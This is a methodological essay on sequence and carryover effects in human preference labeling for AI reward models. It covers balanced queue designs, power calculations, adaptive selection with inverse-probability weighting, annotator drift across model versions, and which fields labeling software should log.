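| Community Alignment | Follows the conversation after the first turn | Main text refers to an appendix for procedure | Main text refers to an appendix for procedure | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |
| Memory-Aware Reward Modeling | 15 selected pairs, order not stated | Not stated | About 30 minutes for the whole task | One |

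None of these accounts mentions a separate random order for each annotator, though some smaller studies, such as LLMAdBench, do describe one. The larger projects could easily add a few words about order, so that other researchers would know which effects they can detect in the labels.

### What labeling software controls

Labeling software can serve tasks in a fixed sequence or at random. Label Studio, an open-source tool, uses a fixed sequence by default and offers random sampling as an option. A fixed sequence gives everyone roughly the same order, so majority votes don't average out carryover between tasks. If annotators draw from a common pool, each receives the next unfinished task, so the order depends on how fast the others work. That order is hard to reconstruct later and isn't properly random.

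Random serving can only shuffle tasks already loaded into the project. Thomas and colleagues describe sessions at Bing in which software randomized queries and documents among those available at the time. If a project loads one batch on Monday and another on Thursday, every Monday item can still come before every Thursday item, even when the order within each batch is random.

The software's order may also differ from the order the annotator experiences. OpenAI gave labelers a skip button and asked them to use it for prompts that were too unclear. HelpSteer3 tried to remove unsafe prompts beforehand, and its annotators flagged any they came across instead of rating them, but they had still read those prompts. If the exported data contain only completed ratings, a question about a blocked drain could appear to come right after one about cooking when the annotator had read a threat in between.

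The previous item in a project's log might not be the last thing the annotator judged, because annotators may also work on other projects. Across more than 300 million tasks on Microsoft's internal labeling platform, only 28% of judges worked on a single application each day, and more than half worked on more than one application within any twelve-minute window. Task switching was associated with slightly lower accuracy, but Thomas and colleagues don't claim that it was the cause, since judges may switch when they are already doing badly.

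A useful log would record when each task appeared, when the annotator submitted or skipped it, and which response was on each side. It would also include flagged tasks and, where the platform allows, the type of work the annotator did on other projects. Submission times alone don't show whether an annotator spent ten minutes reading carefully or spent nine minutes away from the desk and one minute clicking.

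### What public datasets record

Some public datasets contain part of this information. OpenAI's CoVal dataset on Hugging Face links rankings of four responses to an annotator identifier, so an analyst can study stable differences between people, such as a consistent preference for neutral answers. Without a time or sequence number, however, the analyst can't tell from identifiers whether one judgment affected the next.

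Hugging Face's *prism alignment*, a copy of the PRISM ratings, includes user identifiers, timestamps and what appear to be durations. An analyst could use these to put each person's conversations in order and look for drift. But the median participant had only six conversations, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, so the data are of little use for studying long queues. Participants who choose their own topics also choose what comes before each judgment, so a link between a distressing conversation and the next rating could reflect the participant's mood or interests rather than carryover.

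Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons, according to the published version of that paper. It has far more choices per annotator than PRISM, which makes it a better candidate for studying individual tastes. To study carryover, an analyst would also need the order of each person's conversations and the rule that assigned the prepared prompts.

A copy of OpenAssistant data on Hugging Face stores a user identifier, a creation date and a rank for each message. The identifier and date sit alongside the message's text and role, so they appear to describe its author. They don't show who ranked the message or when. Sorting the records by user and date would therefore give the order in which people wrote messages, not the order in which annotators judged them.

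The next table shows which parts of the queue model each field would help estimate.

| Information released | What an analyst could estimate |
|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | Stable differences between annotators |
| Identifier and time of each judgment | Changes over a session and links to the previous labeled item |
| Displayed side | Side habits and, if the order is known, a tendency to repeat or alternate sides |
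| Complete queue, including skipped tasks | Effects of the items that annotators actually saw |
| Rule that generated the order | Whether those links can be read as causal effects |

Timestamps can also divide a person's labels into sessions. Thomas and colleagues started a new session after any break of more than an hour, and found that other cutoffs, from 30 minutes to several hours, made little difference. One hour is a sensible starting point for preference data, although an annotator who writes a long justification for each choice may need a longer cutoff.

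Releasing all this data could make individual annotators easier to identify, since working hours and unusual choices can be distinctive. A project can reduce the risk by publishing sequence numbers and time since the start of the session instead of exact times. Researchers could then still see where each comparison fell in the sequence and which one came before it, but they couldn't study the effects of time of day. Developers could also run the tests themselves and publish only the estimates.

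### Bing's recommendations

The most detailed advice on ordering comes from search evaluation. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing labeling jobs for rival systems at the same time and having judges label some documents in more than one batch. They advise balancing which side each item appears on in paired comparisons, mixing queries within a session, and considering a cap on how much each person labels in a session or day. They also recommend measuring differences between judges and reporting the biases and how well the controls work.

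Preference-labeling projects already follow some of this advice. Anthropic often deployed several models at once in the last phase of its project, partly to compare them. Meta did the same for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and collected responses from two different models for each prompt. The same annotator judges both responses in such a pair, in the same hour and after the same previous item. This is a stronger control than releasing two sets of single-document ratings on the same afternoon.

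Overlap between batches is rarer, and none of the main accounts above describes annotators relabeling a fixed set of old comparisons throughout the project. For Llama 2, Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. Relabeling some of these every few weeks would also have let Meta check for changes in the annotators.

Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing queries because a judge who sees clearly different documents is less likely to anchor on the last one. This makes sense for ratings, where the aim is an absolute score, but the advice is harder to apply to paired comparisons. There, an overall change in strictness already cancels, while mixing topics puts more ordinary questions immediately after threats. Grouping the threats would reduce these transitions, but annotators would then spend a long stretch on distressing material. The better order depends on how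 quickly the carryover fades.

Normalizing for individual annotators also matters less when they compare pairs, because a harsh annotator is equally harsh on both responses. Annotators still differ in whether they favor long or short answers. Subtracting each person's average would remove some of that difference, but researchers studying diverse preferences might want to keep it.

Session length is easy to cap, but no study shows what the cap should be for preference labeling. Thirty minutes is reasonable for a small survey but inefficient for specialists who need time to learn complicated guidelines. A company could randomly assign annotators to shorter or longer sessions and compare their choices on the same pairs. Both groups should do the same total amount of work so that differences in practice don't complicate the result.

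### Model version and labeling date

Developers usually label new models' outputs later than old ones, so any change in the annotators over time can look like a difference between the models. Meta, for example, collected preferences in weekly batches, using the latest versions of Llama 2, because it found that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when the language model improves and starts to produce unfamiliar responses.

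Over Meta's 14 batches, annotators increasingly rated the two responses as nearly equal. Better models could explain this, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. But Meta also added annotators during the project, and the existing ones gained experience, which may have made them more willing to admit that they saw no real difference.

A simple test would be to have the current annotators relabel comparisons from the first batch. The share of near-ties on these old pairs should stay about the same if the models caused the change, and rise if the annotators did. Adding a group of newly trained annotators would help separate the effect of experience from that of changes in the guidelines.

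Over Llama 3's six rounds, Meta made the prompts harder as the models improved and gave annotators feedback based on its reviews of their work. These are sensible ways to collect useful data, but they make a simple comparison of early and late labels almost impossible to interpret. Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data available in each round, so the training set combined labels collected under different conditions.

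Anthropic's researchers compared a model trained only on their earliest data with one trained on the same amount of data, drawn equally from the early, middle and late stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The obvious explanation is that responses from better models made better training data, but the researchers also thought that the quality of their workers had probably improved during the project, and warned that this might complicate the result. Having the later workers relabel the early pairs would have shown how much of the gain came from the labels and how much from the responses.

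In the same paper, differences between models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. The researchers attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they also suggest that annotators' expectations may have changed because they had recently been talking mostly to better models. Such a change would be a sequence effect lasting much longer than one comparison. Someone who has spent weeks with a good assistant may see less difference between two poor ones, or may become more sensitive to a fault that both share.

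#### An indirect comparison

Confounding is most serious when two models are never compared directly. Suppose annotators prefer model A to a reference model 60% of the time in March, and prefer a newer model, B, to the same reference 64% of the time in June, so B appears to be better.

But suppose both models are one unit more cautious than the reference, and the weight annotators give caution has risen by 0.2 in log-odds since March. Model A would then win 65% of its comparisons in June, so the apparent four-point improvement would actually be a slight decline. On the Elo scale, which Anthropic uses to compare models, a shift of 0.2 in log-odds equals about 35 points.

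B doesn't exist yet in March, but annotators can label A's responses again in June. If A's win rate has risen from 60% in March to 65%, the standard has moved. Detecting that change with 80% power takes about 1,470 independent labels in each month. Llama 2's batches averaged about 101,000 comparisons, so this check would have taken roughly 1.5% of a batch.

A direct comparison of A and B in June is even better for deciding which model annotators now prefer, because they judge both by the same standard. If the models are equally cautious, the change in how much weight annotators give caution cancels out. If B is more cautious, the result will depend on June's standard. The project still needs the repeated comparisons with the reference to learn how the standard has changed.

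Relabeling helped Bing in April 2021, when one of its quality measures fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The measure usually varied by about 0.1 a day, and the engineers knew of no change to the ranking system that would explain the drop. It came mainly from judges in a few countries, many of which had large populations observing a religious festival that had just begun. Thomas and colleagues couldn't confirm that the festival was the cause, but the score returned to normal with new labels. Without them, Bing might have blamed the search engine for a temporary change in its judges.

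Scores at Bing varied with the time of day, so labeling a baseline before dawn and a rival at lunchtime would have made the comparison unfair. Two systems can be labeled at different times by accident when the new one returns documents that nobody has labeled before, because only those documents go to judges that day. A preference-labeling project creates the same imbalance if it reuses last month's labels for the old model and buys new ones only for the new model.

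Labels can change over time because annotators have improved. If new guidelines teach them to notice false claims, for example, a developer may want the reward model to follow the later labels. Averaging the two periods would then bring back some of the old mistakes. Relabeling old pairs shows how much the standard has changed, but the developer still has to decide which standard to use.

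## A queue design under production constraints

A project can measure carryover and collect training labels with the same queue. Suppose 60 annotators each judge 96 comparisons of four types (coding, safety, writing and factual questions). The order comes from a 16-slot cycle in which each type follows every type, including itself, exactly once. Each annotator judges one lead-in comparison, which the analysis leaves out, and then goes through the cycle six times. Each ordered pair of types, such as safety then coding, therefore occurs six times per annotator and 360 times in total.

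To balance positions, software randomly divides the annotators into 15 groups of four and starts each group at a different slot of the cycle. The types rotate within a group, so when the first annotator sees a coding comparison, the other three see safety, writing and factual ones. At every position, each type then appears exactly 15 times and each ordered pair of types appears three or four times.

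The software also has to decide which coding comparison goes into which coding slot. The 5,760 labels are enough for 1,440 comparisons with four labels each, or 360 comparisons of each type. Since each ordered pair of types occurs 360 times, every comparison can come once after each of the four types, with a different annotator each time. Within those limits, the software fills each annotator's slots at random. If it ignored predecessors, 32% of comparisons would have no label after a safety comparison and 26% would have two or more.

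### What the queue can detect

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether annotators choose the cautious response more often after a safety comparison than after a coding one. Each of these types precedes 1,440 labels. If the labels are independent and annotators choose the cautious response about half of the time, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1440} + \frac{0.25}{1440}} \approx 0.019$$

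or 1.9 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, an effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error, which is about 5 points here. If the analyst looks only at factual questions, each predecessor type has 360 labels. The standard error is then 3.7 points, and the effect has to be about 10 points.

Detecting a 2-point effect takes about 39,000 labels from 410 annotators. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that 19,500 expert judgments of AI responses would cost about $82,000. At that price, the 60-annotator queue would cost about $24,500 and the 410-annotator queue about $165,000. Hate-speech labels declined by only 2.8 points over a batch of 50 tweets, so the smaller queue could easily miss a carryover effect of similar size.

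Deciding in advance to compare safety with the other three predecessor types combined lowers the smallest detectable effect to 4.3 points. Placing each comparison once after every type also helps, because differences between comparisons then cancel. If the share of cautious choices varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 25 points, this placement cuts the standard error of the difference between two types from 1.9 to 1.6 points. But only pairs whose responses differ in caution can show an effect on caution. If half the pairs differ this way, the standard error without this placement is 2.6 points and the smallest detectable effect is 7.4 points.

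#### Clustering

Labels from the same annotator are not independent. Some annotators favor caution throughout, but this doesn't bias the contrast between predecessor types, because each annotator supplies 24 labels after each type. Slow drift also has little effect on the contrast, because each ordered pair occurs once every 16 comparisons.

The contrast becomes less precise if annotators react differently to the same predecessor. If individual carryover varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises from 1.9 to 2.3 points and the smallest detectable effect from 5.2 to 6.4. Detecting a 2-point effect then takes about 600 annotators instead of 410. Longer queues can't replace additional annotators, because even with unlimited comparisons per person, a study with 60 annotators could not reliably detect an average effect below 3.6 points.

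Clustering matters more for the overall share of cautious choices and comparisons between separate groups of annotators. If two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, that person's 96 labels provide as much information about the overall share as 17 independent ones. A project that switches whole teams from one set of guidelines to another also has to allow for correlation within teams. Koner cites sample-size methods for this case, which use separate correlations within and between periods.

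### Balancing part of the queue

Most production teams can't give up control of the whole order, but they can balance some passes through the cycle and fill the rest of the queue however they like. The table gives the smallest effects detectable with 60 annotators at 80% power, again assuming independent labels.

| Balanced passes per annotator | Balanced labels | Effect across all current types | Effect on one current type |
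|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,760 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 3,840 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 2 | 1,920 | 9 points | 18 points |
| 1 | 960 | 13 points | 26 points |

Balancing all comparisons improves both the measurement and the training data, because every comparison gets the same mix of predecessors. If only a subset is balanced, the other labels keep any bias from their order. The analyst can correct them with estimates from the subset, but only if carryover works the same way in both parts. The balanced passes should therefore come at random points in the session, because passes that always came first would include no data from tired annotators.

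Balancing the whole queue works best for a small project, but a large one can get more from having many annotators each complete a single balanced pass. About 2,450 people, each judging a lead-in and 16 comparisons, would supply the 39,000 labels needed to detect a 2-point effect. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 contributors, most of whom probably judged enough samples for one pass.

### Adaptive selection

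A fixed list wastes labels on comparisons whose outcome the reward model can already predict. Active learning avoids this by using earlier labels to choose the next comparison. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, concentrate on near-ties, which they find by estimating a confidence interval for the score gap in each pair. Another label is more useful for a pair whose interval is narrow but includes zero than for one whose interval is wide but entirely above zero, because the better response in the second pair is already clear. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a pipeline that likewise updates estimates of response quality as labels arrive and uses them to select the next pairs.

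Carryover is easier to detect in near-ties, but it is also more likely to change their labels. It would also undermine the selection method, because Zhao and Jun rely on confidence intervals that assume each label is unaffected by the other comparisons in the set.

Adaptive selection also makes sequence effects harder to measure, because it ties order to difficulty. Near-ties tend to come late because the algorithm needs some labels before it can find them, and annotators also seem to grow less decisive over the queue. Beck and colleagues note that model requirements often determine annotation order. They recommend random order until researchers understand order effects better.

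Selecting comparisons based on past answers can make carryover appear where there is none. Suppose an annotator alternates between long cautious and direct spells of equal length, choosing the cautious response 60% of the time in cautious spells and 40% in direct ones. The software serves a safety comparison 80% of the time after a cautious choice and 20% after a direct one, so safety comparisons are more common in cautious spells. The annotator therefore chooses the cautious response 51.2% of the time after a safety comparison and 48.8% after any other type, even though the previous comparison has no effect on the choice.

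#### Weighting by selection probability

The analyst can remove this bias by weighting each label by the inverse of the probability that the software would choose the type of comparison that came before it. In the example, a safety comparison had a 20% chance of appearing after a direct choice, so the label that follows that comparison counts five times. A safety comparison had an 80% chance of appearing after a cautious choice, so the label that follows counts 1.25 times. With these weights, the false 2.4-point effect disappears.

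Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, prove that this kind of weighting is unbiased no matter how the probabilities depend on earlier answers, as long as the analyst knows the probabilities and every option always has some chance of selection. The proof allows the units of the experiment to change over time, which suits annotators who drift. But it assumes that each unit's outcome under a given treatment is fixed regardless of what happened to earlier units, and carryover violates that assumption. If carryover lasts for only one comparison, a project can avoid this problem by treating two consecutive comparisons as one unit and their ordered pair of types as the treatment.

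Weighting also makes estimates less precise. In the example, it leaves about 64% of the information. If the probabilities were 98% and 2%, it would leave about 8%. According to *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019), shrinking probabilities give the estimates heavy tails, so ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable. If the software always serves the comparison with the highest priority, the alternatives have a probability of zero and weighting can't help.

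Analysts usually can't reconstruct probabilities that the software didn't save. As *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) explains, the rule that set them could be different at every step, and each step provides only one observation. To recover the probabilities, analysts need to know something about the rule, for instance that it stayed constant or came from a short list of known algorithms.

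#### Selecting in batches

Separating selection from ordering is simpler. Zhao and Jun describe batch selection as more realistic for large projects. An algorithm could choose the 24 comparisons of each type for an annotator's next queue, and the software could then assign them to slots at random. Past labels would then affect which comparisons are in the batch but not their order.

If the algorithm has to respond to every answer, the project can reserve some of the queue for balanced passes. With four of the six passes reserved, the smallest detectable effect rises only from 5 to 6 points. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a more general reason to keep some randomness in an adaptive experiment. A minimum rate of exploration preserves statistical power for analyses researchers hadn't planned when they collected the data.

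### Grouping by topic

A mixed queue can make annotators reread the same document. Suppose four comparisons share a document that takes five minutes to read, and each comparison takes another three minutes to judge. An annotator needs 17 minutes to judge them in a row, but up to 32 minutes if other work comes between them.

In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan measured the benefits of grouping with chains of three short writing tasks. In simple tasks, such as finding a repeated word, people finished the last one in 14.9 seconds if they had just done the same kind of task on other sentences, compared with 18.5 seconds if they had done other tasks on the same sentence. In harder tasks, such as paraphrasing, grouping didn't change the time significantly, but people rated the last task as less mentally demanding when all three concerned the same sentence (3.85, against 4.95 for the same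 kind of task on different sentences). Quality did not differ in either case. Judging two long responses is more like paraphrasing than finding a repeated word, so grouping by document probably makes the work easier, although chains of three tasks provide little evidence about a whole day of labeling.

Grouping can also change the answers. In *How One Microtask Affects Another*, Newell and Ruths asked workers to label ten images in their own words. Everyone in an experiment saw the same last five images, but the topic of the first five varied. For example, one group started with food and another with other objects. The distributions of labels for the last five differed by 30–50% in total variational distance, the share of one distribution that doesn't overlap with the other. They estimated this by training a classifier to predict from the labels which images a worker had seen first. If it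 is correct 75% of the time, the distance is at least 50%.

People can vary much more in free text than in a choice between two responses, so preference labels may shift far less. Five images on one topic are also a stronger influence than a single preceding item. If annotators justify their choices in writing, though, a project could apply the same test to the justifications. If a classifier could guess the previous item's type from them, that would show that annotators were thinking differently, even if their choices hadn't changed.

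A project can combine grouping with balance by applying the cycle to groups. Sixteen groups of six fill the 96 slots in one pass, and the software can shuffle the comparisons within each group. Only 16 of an annotator's labels then come directly after a different group, so the smallest detectable effect across all types is 13 points. In return, only 3 of the 72 comparisons that aren't about safety come directly after a safety comparison, instead of 18. However, annotators judge six safety comparisons in a row, or twelve when one safety group follows another, and such a run may have a stronger or longer effect than a single threat.

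### Rare or easy items first

Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, tested whether showing rare items first helps. For each of six orders, 20 workers judged whether 30 documents were relevant to a topic. When only three documents were relevant, precision (the share of documents marked relevant that were relevant) was highest if those three came first and lowest if they came last. Workers who started with 27 irrelevant documents marked many of them as relevant, perhaps because they had no relevant one for comparison. When half the documents were relevant, order made no significant difference.

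The first result only just passed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.007 against 0.008), and accuracy and recall did not differ significantly. The experiment also covered only one topic and only judgments of single documents. It weakly supports the sensible precaution of showing annotators a few examples of each item type, particularly rare ones, before the lead-in. For relevance judgments, Qarout and colleagues similarly suggest showing a few known relevant documents first, then the rest in random order.

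Another option is to start with easy items. In *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators*, Lee, Klie and Gurevych (2022) asked 40 volunteers to match tweets to misconceptions about Covid-19, with six options per tweet. The researchers made some tweets harder by including more options that resembled the right one. After ten control tweets, each volunteer judged the same 50 tweets in one of four orders.

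| Order | Total time | Average per tweet, extreme times capped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,853 seconds | 27.3 seconds | 84.7% |
| Easy first, estimated by a language model | 1,273 seconds | 23.2 seconds | 83.6% |
| Easy first, adapted to each volunteer | 1,324 seconds | 26.4 seconds | 83.6% |
| Easy first, known difficulty | 1,060 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 85.6% |

The totals suggest that volunteers saved 31% of their time with the language model's order and 43% with the known order. But the total for random order is much more than 50 times the capped average, so it probably includes a few very long pauses. Based on the capped averages, the savings were 15% and 22%. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

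The evidence for even these savings is weaker than the published p-values imply. Those values are about what we would expect from 500 independent times per group, but each group's times came from only ten people, and some people are faster than others.

If everyone works from easy to hard, position and difficulty rise together and the analyst can't separate their effects. A project could instead use a short practice set that gets gradually harder, then start the balanced queue. Annotators will keep improving after that. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of labeling social influence in text, the average time per text fell from 6.56 minutes in the first round to 5.86 in a repeated round. Some position effect therefore remains after practice, but balancing the positions stops it from favoring any item type.

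### Breaks, fillers, skips and early exits

At three minutes per comparison, the example queue takes almost five hours, so annotators need breaks. Breaks are best placed between passes through the cycle. Each session after a break should start with a new unscored lead-in of the type that ends that annotator's cycle. With six sessions, the lead-ins make up only 6% of the work.

Earlier studies that Newell and Ruths summarize give mixed results on interruptions. In one, workers took longer on the first task after an interruption. In another, short diversions between tasks led workers to complete more tasks, and to work faster. To measure how breaks affect preference labels, the software could give each annotator a break at two randomly chosen boundaries out of the five between passes. Comparing the first four scored labels after boundaries with and without a break could detect an effect of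 about 8 points.

One minute of filler after each of the 24 safety comparisons would add 8% to the queue's paid time, and in the survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues, unrelated questions did nothing to restore treatment effects. Quality-check comparisons with obvious answers are a more economical filler because the project needs some anyway. Inserting one after a random half of the safety comparisons would show whether they reduce carryover.

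Short cycles limit the damage when annotators leave early. If a fifth of them left after three passes, the project would lose 10% of its labels, and the main standard error would barely change. In the tweet data that Beck and colleagues analyzed, some annotators stopped before finishing a batch of 50, so a queue of 96 longer tasks will lose people too. The project should check whether annotators are more likely to leave just after safety comparisons, because that would bias the estimate of carryover.

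When a labeler skips a comparison, the software should immediately offer another of the same type, so that the comparison after it still follows the planned type. The skipped comparison still counts as the replacement's predecessor, so the replacement counts as following its own type.

### Conversations

In a multi-turn task, the annotator's choice determines what they see next, so software can't shuffle the turns, but it can still balance the order of the conversations. Thirty-two three-turn conversations contain 96 comparisons and make two passes through the cycle. The first turns then work like the two-pass design in the table, with a smallest detectable effect of 9 points. If annotators write their own prompts, the software can assign the topic of each conversation but not the wording.

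The first turn of a conversation follows the last turn of the previous conversation, which may have drifted from its assigned topic. The analyst should still classify the previous conversation by its assigned topic, because the software randomized that topic, not what the annotator went on to discuss. Later turns need a separate analysis, because some of the influence of earlier turns in the same conversation is legitimate.

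### Repeated comparisons

Repeating a comparison measures how much an annotator's answers vary when the responses stay the same. In the retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants repeated their earlier choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. People who chose their favored response 80% of the time on each occasion would repeat their choice about that often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

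Agreement was 74% for choices that participants had first rated "much better" and 59% for those they had rated "slightly better". With so few repeats, the difference may be due to chance, and the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points. Participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as disagreement, so the actual reversal rate may have been below 32%.

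*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports high rates of inconsistency even among qualified evaluators comparing complex, high-quality responses. Expertise still seems to help in some tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, agreement with one's own earlier labels averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

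An agreement rate doesn't show why annotators changed their labels, but the direction of the changes gives a clue. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two annotators unknowingly relabeled 80 items each and kept 61 and 67 of their labels. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which is consistent with noise. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away, which is too few to indicate drift.

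In the worked queue, each annotator could judge eight comparisons again in a session on another day. Four would follow the same item type both times, to measure noise and drift. The other four would follow a safety comparison once and a coding comparison once, in random order. If 68% of repeated answers matched, 60 annotators would change about 77 answers in the second set. Without carryover, the cautious choice should come after the safety comparison in about half of these changes. That share would have to be about two-thirds to detect carryover with 80% power, which corresponds to a 16-point effect on an evenly matched pair. The full queue is far more sensitive to carryover, so repeats are mainly useful for checking noise and drift.

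Repeated pairs should have their sides randomized again, so that an annotator who keeps pressing the same button doesn't appear consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who saw repeats with the sides reversed gave exactly the same rating 16 to 19 times out of 24, depending on the question. However, they were rating how similar two responses were, which shouldn't depend on the side. The study also included pairs of identical responses as an attention check. In preference labeling, such pairs would directly measure a habit of favoring one side, because annotators have no other reason to prefer either response.

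Agreement between different people is a weaker check on order, because they may share the same bias. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods which treat judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when annotators share a persistent bias. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their agreement makes the label 64 times as likely to be right as wrong, starting from even odds. If all three had just read a threat, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Placing each comparison after each of the four item types makes agreement caused by a shared order bias less likely.

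*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded its repeated comparisons from training, which is a sensible default. Including them would give extra weight to the comparisons chosen for repetition and to the people who repeated them.

### What to log

*Rethinking Perceptual Similarity for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a queue with several of the necessary controls. Annotators chose which of two images looked more like a reference. The software mixed all kinds of images, randomized the sides at display time, and stopped serving an item after three annotations. It never showed anyone the same item twice, so the researchers couldn't measure self-consistency. Each page displayed 20 items, and annotators may not have answered them from top to bottom unless the page required it. To study sequence effects in data like these, an analyst would need the time of each answer as well as the planned order.

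The worked queue needs the following fields for each comparison, including those that annotators skip.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Annotator, session and team | Allowing for clustering |
| Planned and actual place in the queue | Finding the real predecessor |
| Comparison and item type | Counting ordered pairs |
| Starting slot, type rotation and random seed | Redrawing the queue for a randomization test |
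| Response on each side | Estimating side habits |
| Times of display and submission | Finding breaks and changes in speed |
| Choice and strength, or a skip or flag | Tracking what the annotator read and decided |
| Role: lead-in, scored, repeat, check or filler | Choosing which labels to analyze and train on |
| Selection probability and algorithm version | Weighting adaptively chosen comparisons |
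| Guideline and interface version | Separating changes in the task from changes in people |

If selection is adaptive, the software has to save the selection probability when it makes each choice, because the algorithm's estimates change with the next label. It should also save the probabilities of the options it didn't choose, so that an analyst can check that none was zero.

Submission times are easy to record and can reveal changes that the labels alone don't show. In the Setswana sentiment project, Abdulmumin and colleagues used them to show that the median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Lee and colleagues ask researchers to publish annotation times and order with their data so others can study which orders work for which tasks.

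A small pilot can test the log before the main project starts. Two or three annotators each work through one pass, deliberately skipping a comparison and taking a break. Someone who didn't watch them then tries to reconstruct from the log what each person saw, in order. Gaps found during the pilot are easy to fix, but nobody can recover an unrecorded predecessor after 5,760 labels have been collected.
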